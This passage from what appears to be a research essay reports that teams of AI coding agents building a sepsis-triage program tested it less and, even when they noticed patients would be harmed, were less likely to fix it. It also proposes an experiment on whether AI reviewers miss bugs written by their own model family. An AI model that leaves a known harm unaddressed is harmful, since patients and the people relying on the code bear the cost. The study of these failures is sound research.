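In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was about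 one point lower.

Each coder worked on one module, and the teams were less likely to test the assembled program on real data. Even when an agent on a team noticed that patients would be harmed, it was less likely than a single agent to try to fix the problem. Across the models, the single agents scored 24 points higher than the teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered the harm and attempted a fix. In a second task, building a news recommender, these factors consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

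This resembles the problem with scattered logic, because each module can look fine to the agent responsible for it while the assembled program fails. Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to consider the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

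The experiment measured how agents balanced two conflicting goals, so agents with low scores could have made a deliberate choice rather than missed something. A Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour after being told how each run had ended. This may have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model, so we don't know whether a mixed team would behave differently.

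If reviewers are less careful when someone else is also reviewing, a second reviewer may add very little. Suppose a single careful reviewer misses 30 percent of bugs, while two reviewers who rely on each other miss 50 percent each. If their misses have the correlation of 0.17 from CRBugBench, both will miss about 29 percent of bugs (0.25 + 0.17 × 0.25), so the organisation would pay for two reviews and catch barely more bugs than it would with one careful reviewer.

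### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether a model is especially likely to miss scattered bugs written by models in its own family. Xiang and colleagues varied which model wrote the code and which reviewed it, but each of their problems fits in a single file. CRBugBench has scattered bugs in large projects, but it doesn't compare code written by different model families.

If the model reviewing code shares the assumptions of the model that wrote it, scattered bugs could be harder to catch than local ones. Suppose a model changes `job_timeout` to milliseconds because it assumes that only the network library uses the function. A second copy of the model may make the same assumption and never search for other callers, so it wouldn't open the file that shows the assumption is wrong. With a local bug, the reviewer would at least have the faulty line in front of it. OpenAI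 found that when its reviewer had less computation, recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. That result is compatible with this explanation, but the two kinds of code could differ in many other ways.

To test the idea, researchers could have models from two families make the same changes to the same large repositories and collect the scattered bugs that each produces by accident. The bugs need to be accidental rather than planted because the test is whether the assumption that led one model to write a bug leads another model in its family to approve it. For each bug, the researchers would make a second copy of the program with the related lines moved together. Models from both families would then review both versions, with access to the whole repository and the ability to run code. The results would not measure how well the models catch deliberately hidden bugs.

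Having both model families review both sets of bugs separates the effect of reviewing one's own family's code from differences in reviewing skill. In Xiang and colleagues' results, Claude repaired 15 percentage points more of GPT-5.5's faulty drafts than GPT-5.5 did, and the two repaired equal shares of Claude's. Averaged over both writers, reviewers did about 7.5 points worse on their own family's drafts, but with only ten faulty drafts from Claude, that could easily be chance. The new experiment would need far more bugs, and it would compare this penalty between the scattered and gathered copies. If the penalty were larger for scattered bugs, a company would have good reason to use a reviewer from another family for changes with distant effects. If there were no penalty, it could choose the strongest reviewer available.
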